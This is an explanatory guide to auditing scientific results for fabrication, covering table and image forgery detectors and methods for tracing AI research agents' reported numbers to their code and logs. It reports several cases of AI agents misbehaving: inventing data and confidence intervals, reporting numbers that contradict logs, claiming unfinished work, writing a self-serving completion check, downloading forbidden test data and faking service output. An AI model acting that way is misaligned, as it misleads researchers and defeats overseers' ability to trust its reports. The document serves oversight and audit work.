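Some inventions involve too few numbers for statistical tests. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was combining results from feeding trials but couldn't read one source's tables because they were images. It assumed a typical weight gain of about 2,800 g for the control group, worked out the other groups' averages from fragments of text, and reported combined effects with confidence intervals. A few averages are not enough for a test of last digits, so an auditor would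 have to open the source and look for the averages there.

Asking a chatbot whether a table looks real is a poor substitute for these tests. *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (Slokom, Slokom and Kante, 2026) tested two models on 20-row samples of real and synthetic census data. Llama 3.1 8B called 98% of the tables from one dataset real and every table from the other synthetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes in several conditions, but when it also received summary statistics for the second dataset, it accepted every table from one of the three data generators as real. Each condition had only about ten tables, and both models are now old. The models' average stated confidence was between 82% and 99% whether they were right or wrong, so an auditor couldn't have used it to decide which answers to trust.

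## Examining result tables and images

Without the raw data, an auditor has only the report's tables and figures. Arithmetic checks, such as the GRIM test for impossible means, still work on tables. Researchers have also started to look for signs that a model wrote a table, and investigators have long searched images for signs of copying.

### How TAB-AUDIT scores a table

In a genuine paper, a table's labels and numbers come from the same experiment. A model that invents a table can imitate the labels of similar tables in its training text, but it has to make up numbers that fit them. *TAB-AUDIT* describes a program that looks for a poor fit between the labels and the numbers.

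The program makes two versions of each table. One keeps the title, headings and row labels but replaces every number with a placeholder. The other keeps only the numbers, split into single digits, so 12.34 becomes "1 2 . 3 4". A language model then reads each version, and the program calculates its perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text. For a text of n tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

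If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Predictable text has low perplexity.

The mismatch score compares the two versions:

z = PPL(digits) − PPL(text), and mismatch = sign(z) × log(1 + |z|).

For example, perplexities of 12 for the digits and 5 for the text give z = 7 and a mismatch of log 8, or about 2.1. The logarithm reduces the influence of extreme tables. A high score means the numbers look unusual beside fairly ordinary labels, as the researchers expected in fabricated tables. Comparing two versions of the same table should also cancel some of the effect of an unfamiliar topic.

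The program also measures simpler features, such as the number of rows and columns and the arithmetic links between cells. Real tables often contain these links because authors report totals and improvements. In one human-made table, the training, evaluation and test set sizes add up to the stated total of 353,266 examples. The next table gives some of the averages.

| Feature | Human tables | GPT-4o tables |
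|---|---|---|
| Rows where one number is about the difference between two others | 50% | 24% |
| Rows where one number is about the percentage change between two others | 36% | 17% |
| Columns that only rise or only fall | 19% | 42% |
| Share of a table's numbers that are its most common value | 11% | 20% |
| Average number of decimal places | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Individual tables vary widely around these averages, so none of these features is much use alone. Most of them also depend on the size of the table. Three different numbers in random order will consistently rise or consistently fall one time in three, but five numbers will do so only one time in 60. In longer rows, one number is also more likely to match the difference between two others by coincidence. If GPT-4o wrote smaller tables than people do, its tables would look tidier and have fewer arithmetic links even if the numbers were real.

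### How well it detects fakes

The researchers collected 1,215 recent human-written papers on language processing and generated 1,173 fake ones, 976 with GPT-4o and 197 with GPT-5.2. For each fake, the model received abstracts of related papers and wrote a full paper with result tables, without running an experiment. The researchers then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to separate the human papers from the GPT-4o ones.

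They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine papers wrongly flagged as the threshold for flagging a paper changes. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine paper, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means that every fake scores higher than every genuine paper.

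The program reached an AUROC of 0.987 on GPT-4o papers that it had not seen in training, and 0.883 on GPT-5.2 papers. Three doctoral students in computer science scored 0.66 on 50 tables, but they saw each table on its own, while the program could combine all the tables in a paper.

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a journal or an auditor can use only the strict ones, because the others would flag far too many genuine papers. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of human papers, the program caught 93% of the GPT-4o fakes but only 22% of the GPT-5.2 fakes. It flagged 5.4% of human papers in both tests. Most GPT-5.2 fakes scored higher than a typical human paper but lower than the most unusual human papers.

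If 3% of papers were fabricated, about 35% of the flags would be correct if the fakes were like GPT-4o's, and 11% if they were like GPT-5.2's. The paper gives no results for a 1% false-positive limit, which a journal with thousands of submissions might need.

The threshold is also imprecise because the researchers set it using only 51 human papers. In a further experiment with a simpler version of the program, a threshold meant to wrongly flag at most 5% of human papers flagged between 4% and 17% of them, depending on which language model calculated the perplexities.

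The full results also undercut the paper's main idea, because the mismatch score was the weakest feature when used alone. The ranges below cover three language models.

| Features used | AUROC on GPT-4o papers |
|---|---|
| Mismatch score | 0.64–0.79 |
| Perplexity of the text | 0.84–0.85 |
| Perplexity of the digits | 0.86–0.89 |
| Digit patterns and decimal places | 0.95 |
| Table shape | 0.96 |
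| All features, random forest | 0.99 |

The shape of the tables, without their numbers, was almost enough to identify GPT-4o's papers. This probably reflects how GPT-4o tends to lay out tables or the template it had to follow, so the signal could easily disappear with another model or a different prompt.

One of the GPT-5.2 fakes shows how much harder newer fabricated tables are to detect. It compares four question-answering systems in four language settings, and all four averages are correct to one decimal place. The only obvious oddity is that every column rises from the first system to the last. Real papers can show the same pattern, since authors often list systems from worst to best.

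### What the comparison leaves out

Every AI-written paper in this test had invented results, while the human papers presumably had real ones. A program could therefore succeed by recognising how models lay out tables, without detecting fabrication.

Suppose an auditor is checking an AI research agent that ran a real experiment and reported the results in a small, tidy table with one decimal place. The detection program might flag the table because it looks like GPT-4o's work. It might also pass a table of numbers that a person invented but formatted in the usual way. To find out whether the program detects fabrication, researchers would need to test it on genuine and invented tables from the same agent.

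The fakes also came from one field, where result tables follow similar conventions. The program takes the median of each feature across a paper's tables, so it may miss a single invented table among several real ones.

The researchers also ran the program on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 ACL conferences, and it flagged 17 (1.2%). If it had wrongly flagged 5.4% of genuine papers, as in the test, it would have produced about 79 false positives. The false-positive rate evidently differs between collections, so the 17 flags don't show how common fabrication is. *TAB-AUDIT* recommends using the scores only to choose papers for manual review.

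### Searching for copied images

Photographs in biomedical papers are usually evidence. A western blot, for example, shows proteins as dark bands in vertical lanes, one lane for each sample. If the same bands appear under two different labels, at least one label is wrong.

Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, checked the images in 20,621 papers from 40 journals by eye and found inappropriate duplications in 782 papers (3.8%). They sorted each of these papers into one of three categories according to its most serious problem.

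| Category | What they saw | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple duplication | The same image under two labels | 230 (29%) |
| Duplication with repositioning | Overlapping images, one of them shifted, rotated or flipped | 356 (46%) |
| Duplication with alteration | Copied bands or cells within an image, or patches that hide part of it | 196 (25%) |

A simple duplication is the most likely to be an honest mistake, since an author assembling a figure can easily insert the same file twice. Repositioning and alteration take deliberate effort, so they suggest misconduct somewhat more strongly, but Bik and colleagues couldn't establish anyone's intent.

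Some repeated images are legitimate. Many blots include a loading control, a protein that should be about equally abundant in every lane. Showing the same control in two figures from one experiment is acceptable, but presenting it as the control for a different experiment is not. An auditor therefore has to read the methods before reporting a match.

A duplication is also a reason to check the authors' other work. When Bik and colleagues examined 2,425 more papers by first and last authors whose work had duplications, 11.1% had duplications too, nearly three times the original rate. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports that later surveys found rates from 6.1% in one journal to more than 25% in another. It also found image problems in 40% of animal studies of a type of brain haemorrhage. These surveys covered different literatures, so they don't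 show a trend.

Software now does much of the searching. Proofig, which sells one of the main programs, says its software finds copies even if someone has rotated, flipped or resized them, and can detect partial overlaps. Proofig and its competitor Imagetwin also compare images with a database of millions of published ones, according to Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers*. This can reveal images taken from other papers, which the 2016 survey did not look for. Bik told the magazine that sleuths still check papers by eye.

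Publishers have adopted these programs partly to save work. Screening before publication reduces the staff time needed to deal with problems, according to *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, from the American Society for Microbiology.

All of this depends on finding a second copy. An image generator can produce new bands and a new background each time, so the auditor would need some other sign that the image is artificial.

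### Detecting newly generated images

Free AI detectors are poor at identifying AI-generated western blots. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested three of them on 48 blots generated with ChatGPT in May 2024 and 48 real ones from 2015.

| Detector | Fakes caught (of 48) | Real blots flagged (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 46 | 22 |
| Hive Moderation | 9 | 6 |
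| Illuminarty | 34 | 28 |

Is It AI? was the best of the three detectors, but if one blot in 200 were fake, only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Cropping also changed the results. When Gosselin cropped each image from four lanes to two, Is It AI? caught only 28 of the fakes and flagged four real blots.

More advanced detectors have similar problems with newer generators. *SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on figures from Nano Banana Pro and GPT-image-1.5. Without further training, none caught more than about 15% of the fakes. Training helped mainly with figures from the generator used in training. After training on Nano Banana Pro figures, a detector called Effort caught 98% of that generator's fakes but only 28% of those from GPT-image-1.5.

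When Hu and colleagues trained Effort on both generators, its average accuracy rose to 96%, but light JPEG compression reduced it to 72%. Saving an image again or putting it in a PDF can easily cause this kind of compression, so an auditor should ask for the original image file before running a detector.

High accuracy can also be misleading. *AEGIS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,795 real academic images and 8,210 that were faked or partly edited with 25 generators. The most accurate detector, AIDE, classified 79.5% of the images correctly, which is less than the 82% it would have scored by labeling every image fake.

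Zhang and colleagues also report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for real and fake images with equal weight. AIDE scored 44.7 out of 100, almost exactly what a detector would get by calling every image fake. In Hu's test, AIDE instead called most images real, labeling 89% of the real figures and 85% of the fakes as real. An auditor can't assume that a detector will make the same kind of errors on a new set of images.

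Human participants in the AEGIS test also struggled to tell whether an image was real, partly edited or entirely generated, and were right 44% of the time. They did better at judging whether the text inside an image showed signs of AI generation, scoring 76% to Gemini 3 Pro's 85%. Reading every label in a figure is therefore a sensible check, although better generators will probably make fewer mistakes with text.

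Specialists can miss convincing fakes too. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GAN-Blot*, showed synthetic blots to two molecular biologists and a computer-vision researcher with experience of misconduct investigations, who missed 81% of them. Six general detectors each caught less than 20% of another set of fakes, which people had checked for realism. The detector Effort caught 19% of these fakes but flagged between 29% and 34% of real blots, so its flags were, if anything, evidence that a blot was real.

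Proofig claims much better results for its own detector, saying it catches 98% of AI-generated microscopy images and wrongly flags only 0.02% of real ones. At those rates, about 96% of flags would be correct even if only one image in 200 were fake. But when the GAN-Blot researchers submitted a small set of their generated blots to Proofig and Imagetwin, neither service flagged any as AI-generated. A clean result from either service is therefore weak evidence that a blot is real. The test doesn't disprove Proofig's figures, since the blots were a different type of image and came from a new generator.

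Nobody knows how often such images appear in published papers. Zhang and colleagues searched Retraction Watch and PubPeer and found only three documented cases, which they attribute to such images being hard to detect. Almost all the evidence on detectors therefore comes from fakes that researchers made for testing, and people who want to deceive a journal may choose or edit their images differently.

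An auditor usually learns more by comparing an image with the rest of the report than by examining the image alone. The number of lanes in a blot should match the number of samples in the methods, and the band intensities should agree with any measurements in the text. The auditor can also ask for the uncropped image and the instrument's original file. A generator could fake these too, but they give the auditor more details to check against one another.

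Most figures from an AI research agent will probably be charts. Whether a model drew the chart matters little, because a program can plot invented numbers as neatly as real ones. The auditor should compare several values from the chart with the tables, then check both against the code and output files if the agent's operator has kept them.

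## Tracing an AI agent's numbers back to its files and logs

Fraud investigators seldom see the work behind a published result, but a data file sometimes preserves part of that work by accident. In 2023, the behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada examined an Excel file from a study of honesty. Excel files contain a hidden list of formulas in the order the program calculates them. The order in this file suggested that someone had moved several rows from one experimental group to another.

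An AI research agent can leave a much fuller record, because its operator can save every script, output file and log. An auditor can use these to trace a reported number to the run and file it came from, which isn't possible with GRIM or statcheck.

An auditor will often have to ask developers for part of the record, because many don't release all of it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 research systems and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

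### How often agents' papers match their work

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each problem, the agent received a published paper with its code and data and had to carry out a follow-up study proposed by a scientist. The instructions required every number in the agent's new paper to trace to a log entry.

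GPT-6 Astra then judged the integrity of all 135 submissions, and only 21 passed. GPT-6 Astra had itself written 11 of those 21, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. None of the other six agents' submissions passed. Of the 114 that failed, 90 had a paper that did not match the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented hard-coded results, which are numbers typed into a program as if it had calculated them.

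A submission had to meet all of its roughly 18 criteria to pass. If it had a 95% chance of meeting each one independently, it would pass only about 40% of the time.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that submissions failed 469 of 2,376 individual criteria, or about 20%. They failed 52% of the criteria on whether the code matched the text and 38% of those on tracing numbers, but only 1% of those on hard-coded values. Many of the discrepancies were fairly small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

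In 2025, an older benchmark, MLR-Bench, reported fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of its coding-agent tasks, as Lee and colleagues note. It tested earlier agents, which chose their own research ideas, so comparing the two failure rates wouldn't show whether agents have improved.

An agent's own checks are a poor substitute for an audit. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that the agent had checked its work too leniently in 58. In one of those 58, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the script that launched the runs. It then wrote a completion check using the same incomplete list, so the check reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished. The agent relied on this check in later reviews.

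### Real numbers in the wrong place

Suppose an agent writes, "The new encoder reached a mean accuracy of 91.4% over three seeds," and reports a mean of 90.2% for the older method. The auditor searches the output files and finds 0.914 among the encoder's results, but it is labeled "seed_1", so it is the score from a single run. The other two runs scored 0.887 and 0.893, so the true mean is 89.8%, which is lower than the older method's. The agent reported the encoder's best run as its average, which reversed the conclusion.

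A misattributed number is one that a run produced but that the paper reports for the wrong experiment, metric or run. To find out how common such numbers are, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 had the right source in the agent's files and 53 did not.

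Of those 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the files only as values of other quantities, and six had no source there. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers exist somewhere in the agent's files. The table gives some of their examples.

| What the paper reported | What the number was in the files |
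|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline method's result |
| An average error over three seeds | The result for a single seed |
| A 1.57-fold increase in the number of quantum operations | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

The last example shows why the 81% may overstate how often agents take a number from the wrong place. The files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by coincidence. When the researchers made reported numbers wrong by shifting them seven units in the last decimal place, 88% still matched an entry in the files. If an agent had invented the 1.57, it would still have been labeled as a number from the wrong source. But few matches were with unrelated lines such as timers, and most of the other patterns look like genuine mix-ups.

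The six numbers without a source aren't necessarily fabrications either. Some came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others as it wrote, without saving them.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues regard misattribution mainly as a problem of poor record-keeping. They don't report whether the errors tended to favour the agent's method. Knowing this would help distinguish careless copying from selective reporting, so an auditor who finds several misattributed numbers should check whether each one makes the agent's method look better or worse.

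### Matching a number to its source

The obvious automated check, searching the agent's files for the reported value, missed between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample, because most of them were in the files.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks the context. It collects the words around the number in the paper, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. It then compares these with the words in the label and file path of each matching entry. If C is the set of words from the paper and E is the set from the file, the score is

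s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|).

Here |C ∩ E| is the number of words the two sets share, and |C ∪ E| is the number of distinct words across the two sets. The score must be at least 0.12.

In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched an entry labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a score of 0.38. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program didn't certify it. The human labels agreed with the program in both cases.

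The second test uses decoys, which are nearby values that the paper did not report. For a reported value of 0.4583, the program scores ten decoys from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in the same way. It certifies the reported number only if that number scores higher than every decoy. This guards against false matches in files full of similar results with similar labels, where almost any value would have a plausible match. Of a set of deliberately wrong values, the program certified 1.3% with the decoy test and would have certified 18.9% without it.

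The program certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those (92%) had the right source. On submissions chosen after the researchers had fixed the rules, it was right for 27 of 29. But it certifies only about 23% of the results in a typical paper.

A number that the program doesn't certify may still be correct. Most of the uncertified numbers had a proper source, 19 of 31 in the later sample and 61 of 95 in the earlier one. The program often missed the source because a sentence contained several numbers, which added unrelated words to the context, or because an entry with a vague label scored higher than the correct one.

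The program can also certify a misattributed number. In the encoder example, the sentence has about seven content words and the file entry has three: "encoder", "seed" and "accuracy". They share two of the eight distinct words, so the score is 2/√(8 × 7), or about 0.27. That is more than twice the threshold, so the program would certify the number unless a decoy scored as high. The auditor could still catch the mistake by reading the matched entry, which the program displays.

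The program also ignores most whole numbers because they are usually counts, indices or years. It would not check a claim of ten seeds or 400 rounds of training, so the auditor has to count the runs in the logs.

### Using models to verify numbers and judge papers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5. For each number, they gave it the passage from the paper, the three best-matching file entries and the human labellers' instructions. The table compares the methods on 129 results that were not used to tune any of them.

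| Method | Supported numbers accepted (of 94) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 35) | Share of accepted numbers that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 94 | 33 | 74% |
| Context and decoy program | 51 | 6 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 11 | 89% |
| Program and model both accept | 51 | 1 | 98% |

The model accepted far more of the supported numbers than the program did, but across all 211 results it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the program accepted seven. A sensible procedure is to accept the numbers that both methods accept and have a person check the rest, starting with those behind the main conclusions. The two people who labelled the same 48 numbers by hand agreed on 45 of them, though both belonged to the research team.

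The verdict on a whole paper depends more on the judge. When the same researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two agreed on 22. The 21 passes out of 135 therefore partly reflect GPT-6 Astra's strictness. Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight ones, so GPT-6 Astra's high marks for its own company's agents probably aren't just favouritism. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

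A judge can also miss problems by checking only a few numbers. As the judge, GPT-6 Astra applied about 2.4 number-tracing criteria per paper, and Claude Opus 5.5's papers did well on them. Yet the program certified 14% of the numbers in those papers, compared with 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's papers and 76% in GPT-6 Astra's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the headline numbers were right while many of the others were hard to trace, but they haven't tested this on a labelled sample. An auditor should still pick numbers from both the abstract and the body of the paper.

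### Comparing the paper with the code

Even a number from the right run is misleading if the code did something different from what the paper describes. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, a system that looks for such mismatches in two stages.

The static audit lists the paper's claims about methods, data, settings and results, finds the corresponding code and compares the two without running anything. The dynamic audit then runs the experiments and compares the output with the paper. ReAgent may make small repairs, such as correcting a file path, but may not change the method, since it would then be testing a different experiment.

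To test the system, the researchers audited 96 agent-written reports and their code by hand. They found at least one static problem in 28 of the reports.

| Type of mismatch | What it means | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Different method | The code runs, but its main steps differ from the description | 10 |
| Data leakage | Test data or answers influenced training or the choice of settings | 7 |
| False settings | The code omits the stated settings or uses other values | 4 |
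| Missing method | The code doesn't contain the method | 4 |
| Dummy method | The method is in the code but never runs | 1 |
| Hard-coded results | Someone typed the reported numbers into the code | 1 |
| Substituted data | The code uses synthetic data or a small subset in place of the stated dataset | 0 |
| Other | Undocumented settings, missing software and similar faults | 6 |

Shen and colleagues found no substituted data, but they had excluded 92 of their 188 reports because they couldn't verify them. For 79 of those, a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Most agents in SciIntegrity-Bench invented data when the data they needed were missing, so the excluded reports may be the ones where substitution was most likely.

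Running the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 of the 96 cases, but eight of those 33 had a problem that can be found without running the code, which an auditor who only reran the experiments would have missed. In another example, a report credited a particular way of adding features to the data with reducing error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique.

A failed rerun is weak evidence of a false claim. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent reproduced only 30.66 because a file that should have held a trained model contained a web page. ReAgent labelled the case "blocked" instead of "mismatched", because nobody could run the full experiment without the model.

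ReAgent's static audit caught 23 of the 28 reports with problems. Its published accuracy figures imply that it also flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones, so about 41% of its flags were wrong. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, caught 19 and wrongly flagged 47 using the same underlying model. Someone therefore has to read the code behind each flag.

Rerunning code has exposed problems in other systems too. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers from five AI research systems, including their own, ScientistOne. They reran each solution and compared its score with the one in the paper. Only 42% of the scores matched for the worst system. They also found that the described method matched the code in 14 of 15 ScientistOne papers, compared with 20% to 80% of papers from the other four systems. The same team designed the audit and the winning system, so an independent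 test would be more convincing.

### Audit agents

A long run can produce far more code and logs than a person can read. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a copy of its code, results and reports, called a checkpoint, after each step. Separate audit agents can search these checkpoints to find the evidence for a claim, reproduce a result or explain why the research agent made a decision.

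The researchers tested this by taking 50 claims from one of the system's reports and altering 25 of them to make the results look better. An audit agent using GPT-5.6 Sol then had to find the altered claims. Its F1 score was 0.965 out of 1 with the full record, compared with 0.268 with only the report. *From FAIR to AWARE* cites an earlier experiment with a smaller gain, in which a model detected planted problems with 55% accuracy from the paper alone and 82% when it also had the logs and code.

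How a system organises its record also affects how well auditors do. They did worse on the records of two other research systems, even though those records usually contained the evidence. One altered claim gave the share of data available in one colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the main summary pointed to another file for the true value.

In a second test, people had an hour to find errors that Queen and colleagues had planted in a research paper. Four people had only the paper and code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. Four others also had the checkpoints and an audit agent, and found an average of 3.5 each. The groups were small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The checkpoints may also have helped, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the audit agent.

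An audit agent also helped with a real problem: the research agent had downloaded test data despite instructions to avoid it while building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations. This could inflate a test score without leaving any sign in the paper. The audit agent traced the download to a particular round of work. The researchers then went back to the last checkpoint before the download, blocked access to the data and reran the later rounds.

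Audit agents make mistakes too. One reported a numerical error in a paper but withdrew the claim when a participant pointed to a figure that supported the number. The auditor should ask the agent for the file and line behind each finding, then open the file and check.

### Checking citations against the search log

An auditor can check an agent's citations against its search results if the operator has kept them. *From FAIR to AWARE* reports an audit of a literature review written by an Earth-science agent. Seven of the 21 DOIs the review cited were absent from the agent's search results, and some of these had formatting errors typical of a model writing from memory. The developers now check every DOI against the sources the agent retrieved.

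This check compares two lists, so it is quick and doesn't depend on how well a public database covers the subject. However, a DOI missing from the log may still belong to a real paper that the model remembered correctly, so the auditor still has to look it up. Even if the paper exists, the agent didn't retrieve it during the run, so any detailed claim about its contents needs checking.

The seven DOIs came from one session, and the developers warn against using their list of incidents to estimate how often such failures occur.

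A DOI may appear in the log only because it was in a list of search results, and the agent may never have opened the paper. The auditor should check whether the agent later loaded the full text. If the agent loaded only the abstract, its claims about the paper's methods or detailed results may have no basis.

### Records an agent must keep

None of these checks works if the operator keeps only the final paper and the latest version of the code. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, although the instructions had listed what to provide. An operator who wants an agent's work to be auditable should keep at least the following:

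- The code version, random seed, software environment, logs and outputs for each run, along with a hash of the data. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. *Paper Pilot* (2026) proposes linking every reported number to these records, but its developers haven't yet built the software to do it.
- A dated plan from before the evaluation runs, so that an auditor can tell whether the agent changed its goals after seeing the results.
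- Failed and abandoned runs. Without them, a report of the best of ten runs looks the same as a report of the only run.
- Every search, the results it returned and the documents the agent opened.
- Instructions from people during the run, kept separate from the model's own suggestions. The record format in *From Prose to Properties* (2026) marks both of these and also labels the work that the agent actually carried out.

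The record should also link each claim to its evidence. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose storing each claim as a separate item, with the file it relies on, the exact value taken from that file and the result of any check. If a paper claimed an improvement of 4.2 percentage points and the experiment log showed less, an auditor could find the conflict without reading thousands of log entries. The proposed log is also append-only, so a correction adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place.

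Developers can prevent many misattributed numbers by having a program insert results into the paper directly from clearly labelled files. Similarly, ScientistOne gives each factual claim in its drafts a tag identifying the supporting log line, score or citation, and software checks the tags. The finished paper doesn't include the tags, so an auditor should ask for the tagged draft.

Ideally, software outside the agent's control writes the log. An agent that can edit its own records could change them after a failed run, or create a file that looks like the output of a service it never called, as Qwen did in SciIntegrity-Bench.

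### What a faithful record cannot prove

A complete and accurate record shows what the agent did, but the work itself may still be wrong. For example, a script might draw 2,400 sensor readings from a random-number generator and save their average. The program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote could certify that average, because it checks only whether the paper's number matches a suitably labelled result. The auditor also has to trace the result back to the script, and the script back to the original data.

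Tracing a score to its log can also miss selective reporting. In InnovationEval, every score the agents submitted came from one of their runs, so an auditor would notice the selection only by counting the other runs.

Rerunning the code repeats any mistakes in it. *From FAIR to AWARE* describes an agent that analysed the water balance of large river basins but did not adjust for how much of each grid cell was land. The code ran without an error message, and the results were within a few per cent of the correct ones, so the figure looked right. To find the mistake, someone had to compare the results with a trusted calculation or know that the adjustment was necessary.

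The log can also be wrong. In another incident that *From FAIR to AWARE* describes, a software change broke an agent's literature search, but the system recorded each crash as a search that had found no relevant documents. The developers discovered the fault later, from 28 identical errors in the logs. In a third case, a tool retrieved only part of a climate series, reported that it had the full period and saved the incomplete file with the full date range in its name. An auditor who trusted the file name would have missed the gap, but checking the first and last dates in the data would have revealed it.

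## Weighing the flags and deciding what to do

An audit usually produces a list of flags, and some of them will be wrong. Before acting on a flag, the auditor needs to estimate how likely it is to be right and work out what it would prove if it were.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a publisher screens 10,000 biomedical papers for invented references. At the rate the *Lancet* audit found for early 2026, one paper in 277, about 36 of them would contain at least one. A check that catches 90% of these papers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 33 correct flags and 100 false ones, so about one flag in four would be right. At the rate of one paper in 60 that *Nature*'s investigation suggested, about 60% of the flags would be right.

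The 1% is a share of papers, not of references. A program that wrongly flags 1% of genuine references will flag at least one reference in about a third of sound papers with 40 references, because 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.33. An auditor choosing a tool should find out whether its developer measured the error rate per paper or per reference.

### Combining checks

A second check on the 133 flagged papers can remove most of the false flags. If it has the same error rates as the first check and makes errors independently of it, it will again flag 29 of the 33 faulty papers but only one of the 100 sound ones, so about 97% of the remaining flags will be correct.

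In terms of odds, the calculation is

odds after two flags = b/(1 − b) × s₁/f₁ × s₂/f₂.

Here b is the base rate, and s₁ and f₁ are the shares of faulty and sound papers that the first check flags. The shares for the second check, s₂ and f₂, apply only to papers that the first check flagged. The odds that a paper is faulty start at 1 to 276. Each flag multiplies them by 0.9/0.01, or 90, so they are about 1 to 3 after one flag and 29 to 1 after two.

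A second check adds much less when its false flags have the same cause as the first's, such as when both search databases that omit the same regional journals. If the second check repeats 80 of the 100 false flags, it multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by only 0.9/0.8, which raises the share of correct flags from 25% to 27%.

The *Lancet* team looked up its flagged references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. These databases overlap, and OpenAlex takes many of its records from Crossref, so four failed searches are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be. The journal's own table of contents is a better second check.

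An auditor who wants to miss as few faulty papers as possible can flag any paper that either check flags. If the checks are independent, this would catch nearly all of the 36 faulty papers but also flag about 198 sound ones, so only 15% of the flagged papers would be faulty.

Different language models can serve as partly independent checks. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Repeated runs of the same model found no additional errors.

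Repeated runs can also add false flags. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that, in each run, lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. After ten runs, someone has to read about 100 reported problems to find one critical error.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured how much different systems overlap in the planted errors they catch in astrophysics papers. Their own system, Skepthical, reads the cited papers and runs code to check numbers. The correlation between the errors it caught and those caught by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was only 0.27 overall and about 0.04 for citation and numerical errors. But neither Litvak nor Zubeldia's team measured whether different systems raise the same false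 flags, and the calculation depends just as much on that.

### What a flag shows

A failed hard-constraint check shows that there is an error, provided the auditor applied the constraint correctly. A pattern flag shows only that a document resembles other suspect documents, which is reason to look more closely but not enough to draw a conclusion. Neither shows who caused any problem or why.

Even a publisher can correctly identify a fault in a paper but mistake its cause. Sage had to correct its retraction notice for a February 2022 paper that contained tortured phrases such as "attractive resonance" for "magnetic resonance". According to Retraction Watch, Sage had apparently overlooked in the original notice that such phrases are older than large language models.

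Authors who write in a second language are especially likely to be falsely suspected. Translation software can make honest prose look machine-written, as Cabanac and colleagues found, and these authors may cite regional journals that the main databases omit. A style flag and an unmatched reference can therefore both result from the author's language, so an auditor shouldn't count them as independent signs of fabrication.

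Edward Tian, whose company GPTZero sells software for detecting both hallucinated citations and AI-written text, told Fortune (2026) that the two are different classes of problem. He has a point, since an author can answer a reference flag by producing the cited work but has no similar way to disprove a style score. Mo and colleagues warn that risk scores based on a person's institution or publication history can lead to unfair accusations, and that screening could further disadvantage researchers in poorer countries.

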